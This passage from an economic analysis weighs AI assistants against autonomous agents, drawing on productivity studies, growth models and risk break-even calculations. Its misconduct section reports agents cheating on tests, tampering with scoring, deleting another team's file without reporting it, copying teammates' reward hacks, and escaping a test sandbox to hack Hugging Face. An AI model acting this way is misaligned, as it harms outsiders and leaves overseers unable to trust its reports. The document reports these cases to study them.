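The evidence for assistants is stronger, because researchers have compared workers with and without them. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* summarises the main results. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang randomly gave some of 453 professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks. Those with access took 40% less time and produced work of 18% higher quality. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer support workers and found that an assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14%. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Cui and colleagues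 found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. In all three studies, less skilled or less experienced workers gained most.

Assistants do not always help. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that management consultants with GPT-4 did up to 40% better than those without it on tasks within the model's abilities, but worse on tasks beyond them. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers working on open-source software took 19% longer when they used AI tools. The models in all of these studies were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the gains would probably be larger now and fewer tasks would be beyond the models' abilities.

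These experiments measure the gain from using an assistant instead of no AI, while the Perplexity study estimates the further gain from using an agent instead of an assistant. Calculating the share of the benefit that assistants capture requires both figures for the same work. As a rough illustration, suppose a writing task takes 100 minutes without AI and 60 with an assistant, as Noy and Zhang's result implies. If an agent then saved 87% of the remaining time, the task would take 8 minutes, and the assistant alone would capture 40 of the 92 minutes saved, or 43%. If the agent saved only half of the remaining time, the assistant would capture 57%. Both calculations combine results from different tasks and years, but they show that assistants could provide around half of the total saving even when agents add a large saving of their own.

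Programming offers a more direct comparison. Demirer and colleagues (2026), whose research the Perplexity study also summarises, followed more than 100,000 developers through successive generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code, raised coding activity by 40%. Interactive coding agents, which work alongside the developer, raised it by 140%, and autonomous agents raised it by 180%. On these figures, autocomplete captures 22% of the gain from autonomous agents, and interactive agents 78%. Programmers might therefore keep most of the gain under an execution restriction, which would allow interactive agents if the developer approved their changes.

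Some of the difference between generations may come from the later tools' better models rather than their autonomy, and a modern model that only answered questions might do much better than autocomplete. The gains also shrank closer to finished software, to 50% for projects and 30% for releases, because people still had to decide what to build, review the code and release it. If releases are what users benefit from, autonomous agents' lead in writing code overstates what they add.

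### How people divide work between help and delegation

The most detailed public data on how people use AI come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on conversations with Claude. It classes a conversation as augmentation when the user works with Claude, for example by revising a draft or asking for an explanation, and as automation when Claude does the task with little input. According to the Perplexity study's summary of the index, augmentation is slightly more common than automation. The March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) found that the share of augmentation in the Claude app had risen slightly since November. Automation had fallen sharply among developers who connect to Claude through their own software, but it was still much more common there than in the app.

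Automation in this sense doesn't require an agent. A user who types "translate this document" and leaves counts as automating, although a predictor could do the job in one answer. The split is therefore better evidence of how much people want to be involved than of how much of their work requires an agent.

The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) comes closer to the distinction because it compares the Claude app with Claude Code, an agent designed for programming that people also use for other work. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the app. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in the tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the app, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single request.

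A person can get a blog post with or without an agent, but the agent saves up to 12 rounds of discussion. Some of those rounds may have improved the post or helped the writer work out what to say, in which case skipping them would lose that benefit. The report does not compare the quality of the posts.

Much of what people get from the app doesn't require an agent. About a third of its output is explanations, advice and similar answers, another third is documents and other written work, and about a sixth is programs and other technical work. These figures include Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, but exclude Claude Code, so they understate the amount of programming.

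As people gain experience, they seem to delegate less in some products and more in others. In the March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a task in a single instruction, and their conversations succeeded more often. But research cited in the Perplexity study found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent work without approval in more than 40% of sessions. Programmers can test the result, which may make checking at the end safer than it would be for an essay or a business plan.

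People who delegate a lot are at least content with it. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their usage. Users who automated more were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and just as likely as others to say they were learning more. These are opinions from people who chose to delegate, and the survey did not measure what they had learned.

### Revenue from agents

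People sometimes use revenue to measure how much agents are worth. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, of which Claude Code brought in more than $2.5 billion, or about 18%. The share from all agents was probably higher, because other companies build agents on Claude and pay for its use. That share has probably changed since.

Even an exact figure would be a poor guide to the social benefit. AI companies usually charge developers by the token, so revenue rises with the amount of computation. In the June data, a work conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. At the same price per token, the app conversation would bring in at least 15 times as much revenue as the explanation, regardless of their value to the user. More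 valuable work tends to use more tokens, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

Revenue also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and it includes some sales of work that only shifts money from one party to another. Anthropic's March report lists two kinds of automated work that had at least doubled their share of developer traffic in three months: finding and contacting sales prospects, and monitoring markets to propose trades. An agent that writes a thousand sales emails may win customers from a rival whose product is just as good. One that trades a little faster may take its profit from another trader. Both can be worth paying for without adding much to total output. Some of this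 work creates value, for example when a customer finds a better product, but the revenue is the same either way.

### Errors and misconduct

The savings also have to outweigh the harm done by agents that do the wrong thing. The security company Gray Swan measures one kind of misconduct, cheating to complete a task, in its December 2026 *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

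OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The cost of this in time depends on whether somebody notices. In the 60-step example, suppose the user's check always catches cheating, and the user then has to do the whole task again with an assistant. If c is the rate of cheating, the expected saving is

135 − 180 × c minutes

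or about 134 minutes with GPT-6.2 Astra and 22 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the best models, then, cheating that people catch costs very little. It would wipe out the saving only if agents cheated in 75% of runs. These rates come from scenarios written to test for cheating, so they may not match the rates in ordinary work.

Cheating that people miss, or damage they cannot undo, could do much more harm. Cheating may also be harder to contain when many agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A user who rejects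 one bad result may therefore also have to remove it from the shared record or check the other agents' work more closely, which adds to the fixed overhead of delegation.

Delegating work to agents can harm outsiders. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Hugging Face was not the agents' customer and gained nothing from their work. Measures of users' time savings and developers' revenue leave out such harm.

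Nobody knows how common such incidents are. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints that users posted online. A language model rated 79% of these as harmless or easily put right, 17.1% as costly to recover from and 3.4% as severe. Neither collection counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so neither can be used to calculate a rate. If most incidents are minor, the average harm may be small compared with the time agents save, but a few severe cases could account for nearly all the harm.

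An assistant's mistakes also cause harm, as they did for consultants who relied on GPT-4 beyond its abilities. But a person normally reads an assistant's answer before acting on it, while an agent may delete a file before anyone checks its work.

### Productive workers, flat profits

Few organisations report a large gain in profit from AI, although time savings this large should raise profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people at companies around the world in May and June. Among those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% credited it with a significant effect and at least 5% of operating profit.

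This could mean that the tools are too weak for important work. Agents still fail often on long tasks. Anthropic found in its January 2026 report that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, where delegation should save the most time. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents also said that operating costs had constrained their use of AI.

Slow adoption probably explains more of the flat figure. Only about 20% of respondents said their organisation was using agents at scale, compared with 47% for chatbots, so most of the possible gain from delegation could not yet have appeared in profits, however good the agents were. The companies that profited most from AI had redesigned how they worked, while others had added AI to existing routines. Redesign matters because finishing a report in an hour instead of a day adds nothing to profit if the report then waits a week for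 a meeting. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces.

One result is harder to explain by slow adoption. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share using agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year, yet the overall share reporting a profit from AI did not change. Reorganisation may take longer than a year to raise profits. The question is also crude, because a company whose gain from AI grew from 1% to 4% of profit would give the same answer both times. And if all the firms in an industry save time, competition may lead them to cut prices, which would benefit the public but leave profits flat.

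Since far more companies had scaled chatbots than agents, the survey cannot show which of the two produced the profits that did appear. It suggests that a restriction on agents would have cost most companies little profit by mid-2026. The loss in later years would depend on how many of them learned to reorganise their work around delegation, and on whether the same reorganisation would have raised profits with assistants.

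## Estimates of what an agent restriction would forgo

Company surveys and time savings show what agents add now. Estimating what people would lose over decades requires a model of economic growth, and few of those treat agents separately. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that economists have largely studied AI as a tool that firms use in production. Tobias Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models the same economy from 2025 to 2045 in two scenarios. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can also replace workers and researchers, and multiply as computing power grows. Sytsma intends the scenarios as the extremes of a range of possibilities, not as forecasts.

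### The two economies

Output in Tool World depends on physical capital (K), the level of technology (A) and the number of human workers (H):

output = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

A 1% rise in either technology or the number of workers therefore raises output by about 0.65%. In Agent World, agents join the workforce:

output = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ω × N))^0.65

where N is the number of agents and ω is the number of human workers that each one equals. N is proportional to the stock of computing hardware, which gets cheaper by 15% a year until it costs 1% of its 2025 price. From some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also lets agents multiply faster than the hardware itself.

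Technology improves through research:

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^φ

where λ sets the starting pace, φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries, and R is the effective amount of research. The main difference between the two worlds is in R:

- Tool World: R = human researchers × (1 + boost from AI tools)
- Agent World: R = human researchers + ψ × AI researchers

where ψ is the number of human researchers that one AI researcher equals.

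The exponent φ stays at 0.45 in Tool World. In Agent World it can rise or fall by up to 0.03 as agents make up a larger share of researchers, because agents might organise research better than people or get in one another's way. Sytsma finds that changing this setting by 0.01 can change the difference in growth between the two worlds by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

Sytsma has reasonable data for the ordinary economic quantities but very little for the ones that involve AI:

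| Uncertain quantity | Range | Evidence, in Sytsma's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Boost to a human researcher from AI tools | 10% to 90% | Limited |
| Share of output invested in computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% | Limited |
| Workers that one agent equals (ω) | 1 to 10 | No direct evidence |
| Researchers that one agent equals (ψ) | 1 to 20 | No direct evidence |
| Agents per unit of computing power | 0.00001 to 0.01 | No direct evidence |
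| First year in which agents can multiply | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Change in φ as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing a random combination of values from these ranges:

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
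| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

By 2045, tools have added 0.03 to output and agents 2.68, so tools capture about 1% of the gain. Tool World grew faster in only 2% of runs, by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, agents were few and hardly more productive than people.

A handful of runs probably account for much of the 3.68. In some of them, final output was several orders of magnitude higher in Agent World than in Tool World. A single run that finished at 1,000 times the no-AI level would add 1 to the mean of 1,000 runs. An economy that grew at Agent World's median rate of 4.6% would finish at only 1.72 times the no-AI level. Even then, tools would capture only about 4% of the gain.

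### Late growth and discounting

Sytsma also asked how much better Tool World would have to be for people to be indifferent between the two. The required increase seems surprisingly small, at 10% to 23% of Tool World's total discounted output, or 1.2 to 2.8 years of 2025 output. The low end is for a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the runs in which agents do extremely well, and the high end is for a planner who hardly minds risk.

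The loss in discounted output can be small even though the gap in 2045 is large, because most of the extra growth comes late. Suppose the two economies are identical until 2040, and Agent World then pulls ahead until its output is 3.55 times Tool World's in 2045. Agent World is richer for only five of the twenty years. Sytsma discounts future output by 8% a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts as 21 cents. The extra output of those five years is then worth about 2.2 years of 2025 output, or 18% of Tool World's total discounted output over the period.

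The two results also have different denominators, since the 1% is a share of what AI adds and the 10% to 23% is a share of all output, most of which would exist without AI. Growing at 2.0% instead of 1.8% is worth about 0.2 years of 2025 output over the two decades. If agents would add another 1.2 to 2.8 years, tools capture roughly 7% to 14% of AI's discounted benefit. Discounting reduces the loss from a restriction, but the share that tools capture stays low.

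Lowering the discount rate from 8% to 3% raises the loss in the illustration from 2.2 years of output to 5.3. Governments often use rates below 8% for public projects. Stopping in 2045, when the gap is widest, also lowers the estimate. When Sytsma lets the difference in growth continue after 2045, the loss rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years.

A temporary restriction would lose the output that agents would have added during the delay. Sytsma estimates that if agents could multiply one year earlier, the gain would be worth 0.6 years of output in the median run, with a range from 0.2 to 3.8. This is probably too high, because the calculation moves the entire path of output forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. The same formula gives about 0.2 for an economy that grows steadily by 2% without agents. Subtracting that growth leaves a loss of roughly 0.4 years of output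 for each year of delay.

### What Tool World leaves out

Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World's advantage is unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as limited by human population growth. Tool World's AI is also narrow by definition, whereas Bengio's Scientist AI would be general and perhaps much better than people at forming theories. Sytsma bases the range for the research boost partly on studies in which AI tools raised productivity by 14% to 60%. Those studies are a reasonable guide to the tools of a few years ago, but not to a superhuman predictor.

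A simplified version of the model shows how much the cap of 90% matters. With the middle values for population and research, and φ at Sytsma's 0.45, the research equation gives

(technology in 2045)^0.55 = 1 + 0.127 × M

where technology in 2025 is 1 and M is the factor by which AI multiplies human research. Without AI, M is 1 and technology improves by 24%. If M is 10, technology reaches 4.4 times its starting level. The next table turns this into output, keeping physical capital at its no-AI level. It is an illustration, not a result from the RAND report:

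| Research multiplied by | Output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | Share of agents' mean gain (2.68) | Share of agents' gain at median growth (0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (middle of Sytsma's range) | 1.07 | 3% | 9% |
| 1.9 (top of the range) | 1.12 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.55 | 21% | 77% |
| 10 | 2.29 | 48% | 179% |

In this version tools add 7% on average, compared with 3% in Sytsma's, possibly because his starting growth rate already includes some help from AI. The last two columns are also too favourable to tools, because agents could use the same superhuman predictor and benefit too. Research can go ten times as fast only if experiments keep up, which is plausible for software but not for clinical trials. Even so, the table shows that the 1% depends heavily on how good the permitted AI is. With a research multiplier of 5 or 10, a society without agents could be much richer than one without AI.

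Tool World also leaves out the most common use of AI today, which is helping people do their jobs. Its tools raise output only by speeding up research, so output doesn't rise when an accountant or a nurse works faster with a chatbot. If tools made every worker 10% more productive, the production equation would give 6% more output, twice the total gain that Sytsma attributes to tools. The trials of assistants found productivity gains above 10% on some kinds of work, though nobody has shown gains that large for the whole economy.

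Tool World also leaves out narrow machines that work unattended, which Aguirre's proposal and most of the others would allow. If such machines did as much work as half of the present workforce, output would rise by 30% (1.5^0.65 = 1.30). An execution restriction would also let agents prepare work for people to approve, which Tool World rules out. Sytsma's figures are therefore closer to the cost of banning all AI labour than to the cost of any restriction that researchers have proposed.

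### What Agent World assumes

Agent World is equally extreme in the other direction. It assumes that agents are safe, that society adapts to them without disruption, and that they can perfectly replace people in every kind of work. Sytsma accepts that growth would probably be much lower if people and agents complemented each other, as studies of current AI suggest.

The weak-links model of Jones and Tonetti gives an idea of how much lower. Suppose AI does some tasks in unlimited quantities, and those tasks now account for a share s of the economy's costs. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

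(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is again the ease of substituting one task for another. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work that people could do remotely at about a third of the economy. At their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited amounts of it would raise output by only 19%, because physical work would hold everything else back. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 it is 238%. If 19% were all that software agents could add, tools that added 3% would capture about a sixth of the gain. This calculation leaves out the discoveries that unlimited cognitive work would produce over time, so it understates what agents are worth in the long run.

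Sytsma may understate the benefits of agents by assuming that they need far more computing power than the human brain. The number of agents per unit of computing power explains more of the difference between the two worlds than anything else in the model. Sytsma cites an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A petaFLOP-day is the amount of computing a machine does in 24 hours at that rate, so a person's average working day would take about a quarter of one. The simulated agents need between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days, at least 400 times as much. If developers can build agents as efficient as the brain, Agent World could grow considerably faster than it does in the simulations.

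Sytsma appears to misdescribe the report's research equation. In the equation as printed, a positive φ means that existing knowledge helps researchers, but Sytsma writes that it makes new ideas harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Ideas still get harder to find in one sense, because with φ at 0.45, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain by 32%. If φ were instead −0.45, the cut would be 63%.

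The simulations probably used the equation as printed, which implies average technology growth of 1.1% a year without AI, the figure Sytsma reports. A negative exponent implies 1.0%, so the evidence is weak. The exponent's value raises a larger doubt. Sytsma takes 0.45 from research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, but Jones and Tonetti cite the same research and set the equivalent exponent in their own model to −2. At −2, multiplying research by 10 in the illustration above would raise output by 40% instead of 129%. Research would then contribute less to growth in both worlds, and predictors would lose more of their value than agents, because predictors help mainly with research while agents also do ordinary work.

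The report also gives three different figures for how much faster economies grow than Tool World by 2045 when agents make up at least 90% of their researchers. The difference is more than 15 percentage points a year in the introduction, 25 or more in the summary, and more than 30 in the detailed results. In all three versions, economies with few agents among their researchers gain little. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption of agents may bring only a small part of the benefit.

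That conclusion doesn't follow for a society that chooses to limit agents, because the share of AI researchers isn't a choice in the simulations. It is high in runs where computing power happens to be plentiful and agents cheap, and those conditions also raise growth in ordinary production. The simulations therefore compare economies with different conditions and don't test the effect of stricter rules within the same economy.

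### Lower and higher estimates

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) reaches one of the lowest estimates of what AI will add to the economy. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. MIT Sloan reports that he expects firms to be able to use AI profitably for only about 5% of tasks within ten years. If AI cut the cost of those tasks by 14%, for example, productivity across the economy would rise by 0.7%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate of the increase in total output at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

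Sytsma points out that Tool World's extra growth of 0.2 points a year is close to Acemoglu's figure. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Acemoglu counts savings on existing tasks while Tool World counts only faster research. The two gains could therefore be added together. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and calculated that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.7 points a year, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's work. Acemoglu also first published his estimate in 2024, before agents could complete days of work. If agents can now do many more than 5% of tasks profitably, his method would give a higher estimate for AI with agents, and so a larger loss from restricting them.

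Jones and Tonetti's own projections still span a wide range. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes are 13% above trend by 2060 in the version of their paper dated 29 March 2026, and 19% above in another version. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, when incomes are 2.4 times their trend level. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

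Others expect still faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links.

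None of these models separates tools from agents, so they estimate the whole benefit of advanced AI rather than the part a restriction would forgo. They do suggest that the loss from a restriction could be small for years and become very large later. Requiring people to approve decisions adds one more weak link, but this matters little while construction, care and clinical trials are limiting the economy. Once robots can do the physical work, human approval could become the main constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same pattern in AI research, where growth slows as the remaining human tasks become the limit.

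### Longer lives

All of these estimates measure output, so they understate gains in health, where predictors seem strongest. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) suggests that health gains could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth.

Charles Jones has a way to count both. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the observation that extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, while an extra year of life matters more. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. With a standard assumption about how quickly the value of consumption falls (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), his formula for welfare becomes

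welfare = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the share of people who die each year, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and the result is in years of present consumption. Jones compares a world without AI, in which consumption grows by 2% and 1% of people die each year, with one in which AI raises growth to 10% and may also halve the death rate. He does not distinguish predictors from agents, so the two rows for predictors below are illustrations:

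| | Growth | Yearly death rate | Welfare | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 1% | 325 | 0% |
| AI brings faster growth only | 10% | 1% | 342 | 13% |
| Predictors cut deaths by a quarter | 2% | 0.75% | 373 | 36% |
| Predictors halve deaths | 2% | 0.5% | 438 | 85% |
| Agents bring faster growth and halve deaths | 10% | 0.5% | 458 | 100% |

If predictors could halve the death rate without raising growth, they would capture 85% of the welfare gain. This is the strongest quantitative support for the view that people could have most of the benefits without agents.

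This estimate depends on very large assumptions. Halving the death rate in this model means an average life of 200 years instead of 100, and nobody knows whether any AI could achieve that. If predictors achieved only half of the reduction, their share would fall to 36%. The formula also assumes that death rates fall immediately. If agents would bring the same treatments ten years sooner, the table doesn't count the many people who would die in the meantime but could have lived for another century.

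### Who gains, and from what

Total output also doesn't measure how income is distributed. In Agent World, a person competes directly with agents that can do the same job. Suppose agents do nine tenths of the work and total output is 3.68 times what it would be without AI. Under Sytsma's equations, human workers would receive 6.5% of that output, compared with 65% without AI, and their total pay would be 63% lower than without AI. The owners of capital and computing hardware would receive the rest, unless governments taxed and redistributed it. Sytsma warns that inequality could become extreme if only a few people own the AI, and Acemoglu expects even ordinary AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour.

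A restriction on agents would thus protect wages but reduce total income. Nearly everyone could be better off in Agent World if income were generously redistributed, but otherwise most people might prefer Tool World, even though it is much poorer on average.

Losing work could hurt people in ways that income statistics don't record, because many get status, company or a sense of purpose from their jobs. But many jobs are dull or dangerous, and output doesn't include free time, so it would show no improvement if agents let people work half as much for the same income. Sytsma assumes that people whom AI replaces either enjoy their leisure or find other productive work, and does not put a value on either.

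Some output also does more harm than good. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes Acemoglu's warning that cost savings are not the same as gains in welfare. His example is AI that manipulates people online. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of his paper, he calculates that this could raise output by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%. The critic objects that Acemoglu takes the size of the harm from studies of social media and gives no reason to expect bad new tasks to outweigh good ones. The objection is fair, but the example still shows that output and welfare can move in opposite directions. Tools can also be used to manipulate people, so restricting agents would prevent only some of this harm.

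Some of Agent World's output also goes to computing hardware rather than to consumers. At the middle of Sytsma's range, society spends about 5% of output on this hardware, or roughly 0.7 years of 2025 output over the two decades. If Tool World needed much less hardware, the gap between the two worlds would be smaller in consumption than in output.

### How much added risk would cancel the gain

Sytsma's figures all assume safe agents, but they can also show how much extra danger would make a restriction worthwhile. The break-even point is

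added risk = output forgone / output lost in a catastrophe

If a catastrophe would eliminate 100 years of output, forgoing 1.2 to 2.8 years of output by restricting agents is worthwhile when agents would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

The 100 years is not arbitrary. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates from standard estimates of the value of life that an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, which is more than a year's output per person. A catastrophe that killed everyone would therefore cost at least 100 years of output, counting only people alive today. Smaller disasters would cost less, and anyone who also counts future generations would put the loss much higher:

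| Cost of the catastrophe | Forgoing 1.2 years of output | Forgoing 2.8 years | Forgoing 7.7 years (highest estimate beyond 2045) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years of output | 6 points | 14 points | 39 points |
| 100 years | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |
| 1,000 years | 0.12 points | 0.28 points | 0.77 points |

These are differences in risk between the two worlds. If tools also carry some risk, or if other countries build agents regardless, the restriction reduces risk by less, and people have less reason to give up the benefits of agents.

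Jones (2023) gets similar numbers with a different method. He calculates that society should accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction for AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% if the risk-aversion coefficient is 2, and up to 1.9% if it is 3. The limit is 35% if the coefficient is close to 1, where extra consumption keeps more of its value. If AI also halves the death rate, the limits for coefficients of 2 and 3 rise to 29% and 27%, because people could then also gain much longer lives.

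But those limits compare AI with no AI. If predictors alone could halve the death rate, agents would add only the faster growth. At a coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk from agents would then fall from 29% to 4.3%. If predictors achieved half of the reduction, the acceptable risk would be 18%. So the more of the medical benefit people can get without agents, the less risk it makes sense to take for the rest.

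Timing could lower these limits further. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. The gains from agents would then come late and count for less after discounting.

Spending on safety research is another way to reduce the risk. Jones's 2025 paper suggests that spending 5% of output a year for two decades could be justified, depending on how well the spending works, and that at least 1% is justified in most of the cases he considers. In Sytsma's model, giving up agents is equivalent to losing 10% to 23% of output over the same period. If safety research costing 5% of output could remove as much of the risk as a restriction would, it would be the better choice. If it could not, the choice would depend on the size of the remaining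 risk and on how much better tools could become than those in Tool World. Tools good enough to halve the loss would also halve the added risk at which a restriction becomes worthwhile, to between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points.
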